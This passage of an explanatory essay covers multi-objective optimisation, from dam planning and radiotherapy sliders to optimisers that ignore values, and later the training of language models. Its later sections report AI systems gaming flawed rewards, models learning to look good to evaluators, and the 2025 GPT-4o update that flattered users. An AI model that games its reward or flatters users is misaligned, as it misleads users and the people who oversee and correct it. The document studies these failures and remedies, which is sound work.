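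That figure comes from a comparison on energy and connectivity alone, so a plan that achieved it might have done badly on sediment. The comparison also assumes that planners in 1914 could have known about every site. The existing dams came much closer to the best possible result on the other environmental objectives.

Planning by country is better than planning dam by dam, but worse than coordinating across countries. If each country developed half of its proposed capacity in the best way for its own territory, the dams would trap substantially more sediment than those in a coordinated plan with the same total capacity.

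### Radiotherapy with sliders

Radiotherapy planners aim beams at a tumour from several directions and vary the intensity across each beam. They want a high dose in the tumour and as little as possible in nearby organs, such as the bladder and rectum when the tumour is in the prostate. In conventional planning, the planner enters goals, looks at the plan the optimiser returns, changes the goals and runs the optimiser again. This is slow, and the result depends heavily on the planner's skill, according to *Three IMRT advanced planning tools*. Designers who tune a reward by watching how the system behaves work in much the same way.

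The alternative is to compute a set of efficient plans for the patient in advance and let a clinician move between them. *Planning comparison of five automated treatment planning solutions* describes this approach in a commercial system called RayStation. The clinician has a slider for each objective. If she moves the rectum's slider towards a lower dose, the software blends the stored plans in new proportions, and she immediately sees how the doses to the tumour and bladder change.

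Blending works because doses add up. Delivering two plans at half intensity each gives the average of their doses at every point in the body. The town in the earlier example lost land to a road when it combined homes with a park, but combining two radiotherapy plans causes no such loss. Software can therefore create the stored plans by varying the weights in a weighted sum, and fill the gaps between them by blending.

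Several studies have compared sliders with conventional planning. *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* found that, for stomach cancer, plans made with sliders spared healthy tissue better than conventional plans. But one planner made all the conventional plans and another made all the slider plans, so some of the difference may have come from the planners.

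In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment plans*, Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015) had novices use sliders to plan treatment for 20 patients with head and neck cancer who already had conventional plans. Two specialists then rated both sets of plans without knowing which was which. The researchers concluded that novices could make good plans efficiently. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) had doctors use the sliders themselves for 22 patients with brain or prostate cancer. A doctor who knows what matters to the patient can then make the trade-off without explaining it to a planner. All three studies compared plans on a computer, so they can't show whether patients did better.

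The plan on the screen may also differ from the treatment. If the stored plans contain only beam intensities, the software still has to convert them into machine movements. This changes the doses, so the machine may not quite deliver the compromise the clinician chose. In *Comparative Study of Eclipse and RayStation*, Wong, Leung and colleagues (2024) compared two commercial systems on 25 prostate scans, partly to measure this difference.

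### Planning with learned models

Sliders now compete with software that learns from earlier treatment plans. One such product, RapidPlan, predicts what doses a new patient's organs should receive and sets the optimiser's goals to match. Average planning time for prostate cancer fell from 391 minutes to 44, and the average number of optimiser runs from 10.3 to 2.3, according to *Rolling out RapidPlan*. The software saved the least time for cancer of the oesophagus, where planning still fell from 100 minutes to 40.

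Automation can also improve the plans. In *Evaluation of an automated knowledge based treatment planning system for head and neck*, automated plans gave tumours doses similar to those in manual plans and spared organs better, and experienced oncologists preferred them. The paper also lists drawbacks of sliders, including the time needed to compute the stored plans and the experience needed to choose well when many organs are at risk.

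With a learned model, however, nobody sees the trade-off being made. The model tends to repeat the balance between treating the tumour and sparing the organs in the plans it learned from. That may suit most patients, but a singer might accept a slightly higher risk that her cancer returns in exchange for a lower dose to her larynx. She and her doctor could explore that choice with sliders, but a single automated plan gives them nothing to compare.

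In 2026, researchers were still working on sliders. In *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans*, da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues (2026) set out to compute hundreds of plans fast enough for a planner to explore them while the patient waits for treatment. Because learned models save so much time, the better argument for sliders is now that they let people see and change the trade-off.

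### Displays that people can read

A frontier is only useful if people can explore and compare the plans on it. With five objectives there may be hundreds of efficient plans, and comparing them can be overwhelming even with three or four objectives. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods for helping people do this.

One common display is the parallel coordinates plot, which has a vertical axis for each objective and draws each plan as a line across all of them. Flecker and colleagues used one for the Amazon, with the plans for 80 gigawatts in orange. This plot shows every objective at once, but the lines are hard to tell apart when there are many plans. Scatter plots of two objectives at a time are easier to read, but six objectives need 15 plots, and following one plan across them is hard. Osika and colleagues cite an experiment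 by Dy and others that compared four popular displays and found a "ceiling" on how many dimensions people can consider together.

Interactive displays, such as the one Flecker and colleagues built for the Amazon, let people hide objectives, filter out plans and focus on a few that interest them. Other software groups similar plans or searches for simple rules that separate the plans people like from those they don't.

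Lankaites Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin (2025), in *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps*, propose a simpler picture. People set a threshold for each objective, and the software labels every plan good or bad on each one. It then counts the plans with each combination of labels, which gives eight groups for three objectives and 64 for six. In one of their examples, none of 19 efficient plans scored above 50 on all three objectives. Scatter plots of each pair of objectives did not show this, but on the map the "good on everything" group would be empty.

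*Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method* (Dujardin and Chadès, 2016) recommends against computing the whole frontier when there are more than three objectives. It prefers to have the user request an amount of each objective, as the councillor did with 500 homes and five hectares of park, and revise the request after seeing each plan. The paper applies this method to sea otters and northern abalone, the endangered shellfish they eat. The method can reach every efficient plan, including those a weighted sum misses, but users who see one plan at a time may never discover a much better trade-off elsewhere on the frontier.

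There is little evidence about which of these methods helps most. Osika and colleagues found few systematic studies of who the decision-makers are or what they need, and much of the work relies on researchers' assumptions. Most displays are for engineers and researchers, and little is known about how to support a city council.

### Values and options missing from every plan

Better displays can't show a value that nobody made an objective. Dams in Ecuador did well in the 2022 Amazon study because most are high in the Andes, where they cut off short stretches of river, flood little land and affect fewer kinds of fish. Flecker and colleagues warn that these dams could look much worse if planners also considered earthquakes and the distance to the people who need the electricity. Wu and colleagues had included earthquake risk as an objective four years earlier, so at least some of the data existed,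 but a minister comparing plans on the 2022 frontier would not see that risk.

Construction cost was not an objective either. Philip Fearnside of Brazil's National Institute of Amazonian Research says Belo Monte cost more than double its budget. Carla Gomes, who worked on both Amazon studies, told Mongabay that the model could serve as a first filter but could not replace field work with traditional communities.

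A frontier can also leave out options. Fearnside would reject every new Amazon dam above 10 megawatts and build solar and wind power instead. The Amazon frontier includes a plan with no new dams, but that plan provides less electricity than the others. People who use the frontier can't compare a dam with a wind farm that generates the same amount.

*Adaptive (re)operations facilitate environmental flow maintenance downstream of multi-purpose reservoirs* (2024) reports two optimisations of a multi-purpose dam's operation, one with an objective for keeping enough water in the river downstream and one without. The median reliability of that flow was 93 per cent with the objective and 77 per cent without it, compared with 67 per cent under the dam's historical operation. The flow became more reliable even without the objective, but people choosing only from the plans optimised without it would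 not have known how much more reliable the flow could be.

Clinicians sometimes prefer a plan that is not on the frontier. They may have misjudged it, or they may have noticed something the objectives leave out. *A linear programming approach to inverse planning in Gamma Knife radiosurgery* similarly argues that people should never settle for such a plan unless they care about something the optimiser's formula doesn't include. When an experienced clinician keeps rejecting the efficient plans, asking why could uncover a missing objective.

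### Removing an objective on purpose

Each added objective makes the frontier larger and harder to read, so analysts look for objectives they can remove. Malinowska and Torres (2007), in *A Computational Approach to Essential and Nonessential Objective Functions*, call an objective nonessential if the set of efficient plans is the same without it.

The simplest case is an objective that is a weighted sum of the others, with no negative weights:

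zₘ₊₁ = α₁z₁ + … + αₘzₘ, every αᵢ ≥ 0.

Suppose an agency wants to maximise electricity and water for farms, and someone adds a third objective, the income from selling both at fixed prices. If one plan provides at least as much electricity and water as another, it also earns at least as much, so adding income doesn't change which plans are efficient. People might still want to see each plan's income before choosing, and the agency can show it without optimising for it.

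In other cases, whether an objective can be removed depends on which options are available. Malinowska and Torres give an example with two quantities, x₁ and x₂. Three objectives improve as the quantities grow, and a fourth, −3x₁ − x₂, gets worse. If the quantities must add up to 1, every mix is efficient with or without the fourth objective, so an analyst can remove it. But if each quantity can be anything from 0 to 1, every plan is efficient with the fourth objective, even doing nothing. Without it, the only efficient plan is to do as much as possible of both, so the analyst has to keep it.

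A quick check catches some mistakes. The analyst finds the plans that are best on the doubtful objective alone. If none of them is efficient without that objective, the objective is essential. For example, when each quantity can vary freely, doing nothing has the lowest cost but isn't efficient once cost is removed from the objectives, so cost is essential.

Analysts also use a looser test and remove an objective when its results look acceptable in every plan. Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues suggest looking at the range between an objective's best and worst values on the frontier. They consider the objective a candidate for removal if the range is negligible, or if it is wide but the decision-makers consider every value good. Waiting-list survival in the heart simulations might qualify as having a negligible range.

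They warn that an objective that varies little among the plans found so far may vary more in others. To check, the analyst removes the objective, runs the optimiser again, and measures the objective in the new plans. This check is useful because optimisers usually find only a sample of the frontier, and the first sample may have looked acceptable only because the optimiser was still trying to improve that objective. With an exact frontier the check would hardly be necessary, because removing an objective can't add efficient plans except when plans tie on all the others.

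Correlation is a less reliable guide. If two objectives usually rise together, an analyst might keep only one of them. Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues show a case where two objectives conflict in half of the range and agree in the other half, so a single correlation figure makes them look unrelated. A single figure could also hide a conflict between two objectives that agree in most plans but not in the few that people are seriously considering.

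An analyst can decide alone, by arithmetic, whether one objective is a weighted sum of others, but whether an objective's range is acceptable is a value judgement. Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues leave that judgement to the decision-maker or an expert, who may not bear the loss. An energy ministry might consider the threat to fish acceptable in every Amazon plan, while people who live by fishing might accept only a few. The analyst should ask the people who would bear the loss before removing the objective, because afterwards the display will no longer show them what they stand to lose.

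## A mathematical model of an optimiser that lacks one value

An analyst who deliberately removes an objective can rerun the optimiser and see what happens to that objective, but nobody will run this check if they don't know an objective is missing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple mathematical model to work out what a powerful optimiser does in that situation.

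### The assumptions and the first theorem

The model describes the world by n attributes, s₁, …, sₙ. Each is a number that measures something people value. There are four assumptions:

- Utility, U(s), measures how good the world is overall. It rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited. A state of the world is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute.
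- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The optimiser maximises a score that rises with some attributes and ignores the rest. Given enough time, it gets the highest score possible.

The first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose an ignored attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it a little would free some resources without changing the score. The optimiser could then use those resources to improve an attribute that is included in the score. That would raise the score, so the state could not have been final. The argument works for any optimisation method, and however much people care about the ignored attribute.

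Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the optimiser's objective. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. The highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5, but the optimiser ends at about 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero.

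### An example with two attributes

Suppose people value two things, a and b. Their utility is √a + √b, so the first units of each add the most utility. Neither can go below zero, a + b can be at most 100, and the optimiser maximises only a.

| State | a | b | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Spare resources run out | 75 | 25 | 13.66 |
| Optimiser draws on b | 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
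| Optimiser finishes | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Best possible | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |

At the start, half of the resources are unused, so the optimiser can triple a without reducing b. After that, each extra unit of a takes a unit from b, and utility falls. But it stays above 10 until the last of b has gone, so anyone who compares the present with the starting point will see an improvement almost to the end, and may not notice that a value was left out.

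The theorem doesn't determine which path the optimiser takes. If it reduces b from the start, moving in a straight line to (100, 0), utility still rises at first but peaks at only 11.55.

Whether the optimiser leaves people better off also depends on the starting point. From (36, 36), utility begins at 12, rises to 14 and ends at 10, so people would have been better off without the optimiser. From (16, 16), utility begins at 8, and people end up better off even though they lose all of b.

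### When the result is worse than doing nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction then makes the state either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any u, however low, the optimiser will end at or below it, provided that some ignored attribute can fall far enough.

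An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) shows how much the outcome depends on how far the omitted value can fall. Utility is x + y, limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the optimiser maximises only x. Utility ends at about 4.25 if y can't go below 0, but at about −96 if y can fall to −100.

Neth argues that the condition is too weak, because real attributes may have minimums that prevent any harm. In the same example, people who start at (2, 2) have a utility of 4 and end with 4.25. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every case in which utility has a lower limit. The square-root example fails the condition because its utility can't go below zero, even though the optimiser clearly does damage there.

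Neth proposes two other conditions. "Minimal Balance" holds when the best possible state keeps at least one ignored attribute above its minimum, in which case the optimiser can't reach that state. "Actual Balance" holds when some ignored attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. In that case, the optimiser eventually makes things worse than they were. In the square-root example, the best state without any b has a utility of 10, so Actual Balance holds from (36, 36) but not from (25, 25).

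Combined with the first theorem, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion it is meant to support. It is still useful, because people can ask whether it is true of a particular decision. For example, a council wouldn't need a formula for utility to judge whether any number of new homes would make up for having no park at all.

Neth also uses the model to decide when a missing attribute is worth measuring. In the square-root example, the optimiser ends 4.14 below the best possible utility. Measuring b and including it is worthwhile if doing so reduces utility by less than 4.14.

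### Counting every value at the wrong rate

Adding the missing attribute to the score may not be enough. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study scores that rise with every attribute people value but trade them off at different rates than people would. They prove that, when the set of possible states is bounded, some score of this kind brings utility down to a level η or below exactly when

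U(s*) ≤ η for some state s* on the frontier.

If people would hate a particular Pareto-efficient state, some score that counts everything they value will still lead to it. Cross and colleagues describe a program that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. It counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the wrong exchange rate between them can lead it to serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

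How much harm a wrong weight does depends heavily on the shape of the frontier. In the square-root example, an optimiser that maximises 2a + b ends at (100, 0), the same point as the optimiser that ignored b, even though its score counts both attributes. Maximising 1.01a + b gives the same result, because the frontier is a straight line and any difference in weights pushes the maximum of a weighted sum to one end. If the limit on resources were a² + b² ≤ 100² instead, the frontier would curve outwards, and maximising 2a + b would lead to about (89, 45). Utility there is 16.1, compared with a best possible 16.8.

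Cross and colleagues also ask whether people could catch a bad score by testing it. In one example, a program controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. The score matches human judgement on three of them but gives the highest mark to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. A test that allowed one error in four would pass this score, and the optimiser would choose the crash. The theorems show only that such scores exist, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show how likely training is to produce one. They also acknowledge that the bad scores in some of their proofs are not very natural.

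### Three remedies

Cross and colleagues recommend designs that optimise less hard. One is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from a top-scoring share of the options instead of taking the one with the highest score. Suppose that in the square-root example every possible combination of a and b is equally likely, and the score still counts only a.

| Picks at random from | Average utility |
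|---|---|
| All options | 10.7 |
| The top half | 11.7 |
| The top tenth | 11.9 |
| The top hundredth | 11.3 |
| Only the highest-scoring option | 10.0 |

Some optimisation helps, but too much is worse than choosing blindly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Under the paper's conditions, an agent (a system that chooses actions) is safe if it acts at random, but a highly capable agent with a fixed, flawed objective causes a catastrophe. Limiting its capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results. The right amount is hard to find. It could be a tenth or a hundredth, and calculating the averages in the table required the full utility function, which people don't have when a value is missing.

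Another remedy is to stop the optimiser from changing anything its score leaves out. If b has to stay at 25, the optimiser ends at (75, 25) with a utility of 13.66. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under this restriction, people can choose a score such that raising it always raises utility. But they acknowledge that it is hard to keep a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged.

People can also correct the score repeatedly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

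(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

At (75, 25) the sensitivity of a is 0.058 and that of b is 0.1, so b is now the better use of resources. If people switch the score to b, the optimiser moves back towards (50, 50), and they have to intervene again before it overshoots. The optimiser must therefore change the world slowly enough for people to react. It must also not waste resources, because if it might destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

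Combining the last two remedies gives the best result. At each step, the score covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and all other attributes stay fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this eventually reaches the best possible state if the utility and cost functions have suitable shapes.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on utility. If they could do that, they would hardly need an incomplete score. Neth suggests "chill optimization", which requires only that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse. When things get worse, they stop optimising and look for a better score. In the example, they would stop at (75, 25). Even this is hard in practice, because effects can be delayed and things can get worse for unrelated reasons.

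### Tests with simulated agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), agents learned from flawed rewards in four simulators, which covered road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak, blood glucose control and an Atari game. The researchers wrote a "true" reward for each task and nine flawed versions. They then compared agents of different abilities, which they varied mostly by changing the size of the neural network.

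With five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. One traffic reward, for example, replaced commuting time with average speed. Small networks let a car join the motorway from a slip road. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road permanently, which kept the motorway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

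Two of the flawed rewards left out a value. In the outbreak, the agent balanced infections against the severity of restrictions but ignored the political backlash against them. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, when there were few visible signs of disease. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues expected it to be unpopular. In the glucose task, the agent minimised the patient's health risk but ignored the cost of treatment. Agents with larger networks gave safer treatment that was more expensive, even after counting the savings from fewer emergency visits.

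Whether these two results are failures depends on the true reward, which the researchers chose. Many patients would prefer the safer treatment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed the glucose task, making health the true reward and cost the flawed one.

Four of the nine rewards had the right objectives but the wrong weights, and only one of these caused a drop. This is some evidence that wrong weights often do little harm, though four cases are very few.

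Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector they tested did little or no better than guessing on at least one task.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulators to test a milder form of optimisation, which starts from reasonable existing behaviour and penalises the agent for reaching situations that this behaviour rarely produces. An optimiser that stays close to existing behaviour tends to preserve the values that behaviour already serves, including those nobody wrote down. The table gives the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better.

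| Task | Existing behaviour | Flawed reward alone | Flawed reward with best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 outbreak | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three tasks. It also achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement possible with the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about 20 per cent in the outbreak task. These figures are for the best type and strength of penalty, which the researchers identified using the true reward, something a designer who doesn't know what is missing couldn't do.

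Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation with the flawed one under existing behaviour. They train the agent to do well on whichever of these rewards gives it the lowest score. Their agents had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tests a method for repeatedly correcting a flawed reward. The method compares the agent's behaviour with a reference agent's, gets feedback on which is better, and adjusts the reward, mainly by lowering it for behaviour that had scored too high. The agent then trains again. In all four tasks, the repaired rewards produced agents that beat the reference agent, and the method matched or beat every alternative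 tested.

However, a computer gave the answers in these tests, using the true reward with some random error, so the answers already reflected the missing value. Real people might overlook that value, as the students did when they listed their own objectives, or might not see its effects in the examples they compare.

### Where the assumptions hold

On the forum LessWrong, vojtakovarik objects to the assumption that increasing any attribute takes more resources. Two neighbours plotting to burn down each other's houses would both save effort and be better off if they stopped, but the model rules out such a change. It does allow everyone to gain while there are spare resources, as in the first stage of the square-root example. Still, the objection is a good one, because real organisations waste a lot, and an optimiser with an incomplete score might improve things for a long time before it has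 to take from anything else. A commenter replies that better outcomes do eventually take more resources, since they require energy, but that the amount needed grows very slowly.

An ignored attribute may also help to produce one that the optimiser counts. A hospital that counts only the patients it treats still needs nurses who are well enough to work. Suppose, in the square-root example, a starts to fall once b drops below 20. The optimiser then stops at (80, 20), with a utility of 13.4. It preserves b only as far as b helps to produce a, so the hospital would protect its nurses' health only enough for them to work their shifts.

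A rule can have the same effect by reserving a share, as the British liver scheme does for patients with variant syndromes. But people have to know about a value before they can protect it this way.

The model assumes that utility always rises with every attribute. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference where the model appeared in 2020, called this assumption unjustified. More of an attribute may not help people who already have enough of it. If they have far more of an ignored attribute than they need, the optimiser can reduce it a good deal before anyone is worse off.

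The theorems also describe the result of very thorough optimisation, which many real systems never reach. A score that ranks patients for a donated organ can only affect which patient on the list receives it. The score can still neglect a value, but it can't redesign the hospital to increase what it measures. An agent that can take many kinds of action is closer to the model. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that each new tool an agent can use adds more aspects of quality than its developers have the resources to check, so the share they check shrinks as tools are added.

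Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed reward have been harmless, and that designers can usually fix the reward afterwards, though this depends on someone noticing the problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the failure rarely looks like a total collapse in large AI models such as language models, because the model learns to look good when people evaluate it.

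## Language models: training on one reward for many values

Companies that build chatbots want the answers to be true, useful, pleasant to read and safe. An optimiser can drive a value to its lowest level if the reward ignores it. The reward for a language model comes from people's choices between answers, so it rarely ignores any of these values completely, but those choices don't record how much each value counted.

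### How comparisons become a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, and then to imitate good answers. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer recommends apologizing and supplies wording that mentions "unexpected challenges". The other tells the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it.

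Zeng and colleagues treat the polite answer as the better one. It is also longer and more useful, since the student could send it almost unchanged, while the blunt answer may be closer to the truth. The data record only that the polite answer was chosen. Spizzirri adds in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that the same choice could express a moral conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding.

The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues used for kidney patients, with each p written as eʳ:

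P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If 75 per cent of raters choose A, its score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

As with the kidney patients, a large gap between two scores shows only that most people agreed. Suppose 75 per cent of raters prefer an answer with neater headings, and in another comparison 75 per cent prefer an answer without a dangerous medical error. Both gaps are 1.1, so the headings and the error count equally in the reward.

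In the last step, the developer trains the language model to raise the expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y, the best result has

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A.

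| Strength of the penalty (β) | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

When the penalty is weak, training turns a modest majority into almost uniform behaviour. This matters for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people more often prefer answers that match a user's views. If agreeable answers earn a higher average reward, training makes them more common. Companies often check raters by measuring how much they agree with each other, but this doesn't remove a bias that the raters share.

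### What raters' choices reward

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the preferences that are combined in raters' choices. For each of seven public datasets, they trained a small neural network to find 32 recurring differences between paired answers. A language model described each difference in words, and the researchers estimated how each one affected the chance that raters would choose an answer, after adjusting for the answer's length.

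| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
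| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

The datasets conflict. Raters in HH-RLHF marked down answers that complied with dangerous requests, while users of LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so they may be training models on contradictory signals.

Developers can also drop a value before anyone rates an answer, because raters can't express a preference about something that never differs between the answers they compare. In the PRISM dataset, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed much more in content than PRISM's. Both groups of raters had the same instructions.

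These figures are correlations, and the features account for only about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so much of what raters respond to remains unexplained. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, partly because their method is unlikely to detect correctness. We therefore learn little from the results about how much raters reward truth, which is the value most at risk from flattery.

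*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) instead sorts people's reasons into 21 categories. When people explained choices using these categories, they selected "other reasons" only 8.35 per cent of the time. But as in the studies of students' objectives, a ready-made list may suggest new reasons to people as well as remind them of their own.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

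On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see from early use that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

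OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

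For example, suppose the main signal puts an honest answer 4 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer another 1.5 points. The honest answer still wins after any one or two changes but loses by half a point after all three, so testing each change alone would not reveal the problem. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither of its two accounts reports an experiment that removed the actual changes one at a time.

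Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

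The user trial couldn't settle the matter because it measured approval, which the faulty model tended to seek. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, a user who is told that a bad business plan is brilliant might press thumbs-up and regret it a year later.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let some users try updates early, and announce known limitations. It also promised to block releases over problems with behaviour, even if user trials look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. The sycophancy tests should help catch the same fault if it recurs. Acting on testers' impressions could help with faults nobody has named yet, if managers keep to the promise when the figures favour a release. Neither account gives the weights on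 the reward signals, so outsiders can't check how the signals are balanced in the way they could with the US lung score.

### Keeping the rewards separate

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives a system a separate reward for each objective. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to apply it to language models. One project trained separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, then used weighted sums of their scores. Another combined 19 objectives, including honesty and length, with weights that changed with the context. Separate scores let developers see whether an answer lost points for accuracy or tone, but users still receive a model in which the way of combining the objectives is already fixed.

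Other methods leave the mixture open until someone uses the model. A developer can train one model that takes the weights as an input. Alternatively, the developer can train a copy of the model for each objective and average their internal parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₘθₘ, with the λs adding up to 1.

Changing the λs is like moving a slider in radiotherapy planning. Radiation doses add up, but a model with averaged parameters isn't guaranteed to behave like an average of the original models, so a user would have to compare answers at several settings to know what the slider does.

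The formula that combines the rewards doesn't have to be a weighted sum. For example, a developer might want to maximize the lower of two total scores for a conversation, one for truth and one for kindness. Suppose one reply scores 1 for truth and 0 for kindness, and the next scores 0 for truth and 1 for kindness. Both totals are 1, so the conversation scores 1. If the developer instead took the lower score for each reply and added those, the conversation would score 0. Formulas of this kind therefore have to use totals for the whole conversation, which makes training more complicated.

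When groups of users disagree, the choice of formula also determines whose satisfaction counts most. Suppose one model satisfies three groups by 9, 9 and 3 points, and another gives each group 6. The first has the higher average. Two formulas that researchers have proposed as fair rank these models differently. The generalised Gini function puts the most weight on the group that is worst off. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first model scores 5.4 and the second 6. The Nash formula takes the cube root of the product of the three figures, so the first model scores higher, with 6.2 against 6.

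Most of these methods are efficient for only two to four objectives, while one well-known psychological theory lists ten basic human values. Spizzirri also objects that separate rewards only postpone the weighing, because the model must eventually give one answer. That is true, but postponing it lets people choose between results they can see, as with the Amazon dams. For a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day, though, somebody would have to choose a general setting in advance.

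### Limits on some objectives

A developer can also maximise one reward while keeping others within limits, for example by making answers as helpful as possible with no more than 1 per cent of them harmful. People can understand and test such a limit more easily than a weight. But the limit usually applies to the average across all requests. If 1 per cent of requests concern one illness, a model could give harmful answers to all of them and stay within the limit, as long as its other answers were harmless. Separate limits for each subject would prevent this, but only for the subjects someone had listed.

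*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes limiting flattery by requiring that the trained model agree with users' stated views no more than the starting model did. The trained model otherwise stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary training. OpenAI could have used such a limit only if it had already been measuring agreement.

### Written criteria and published documents

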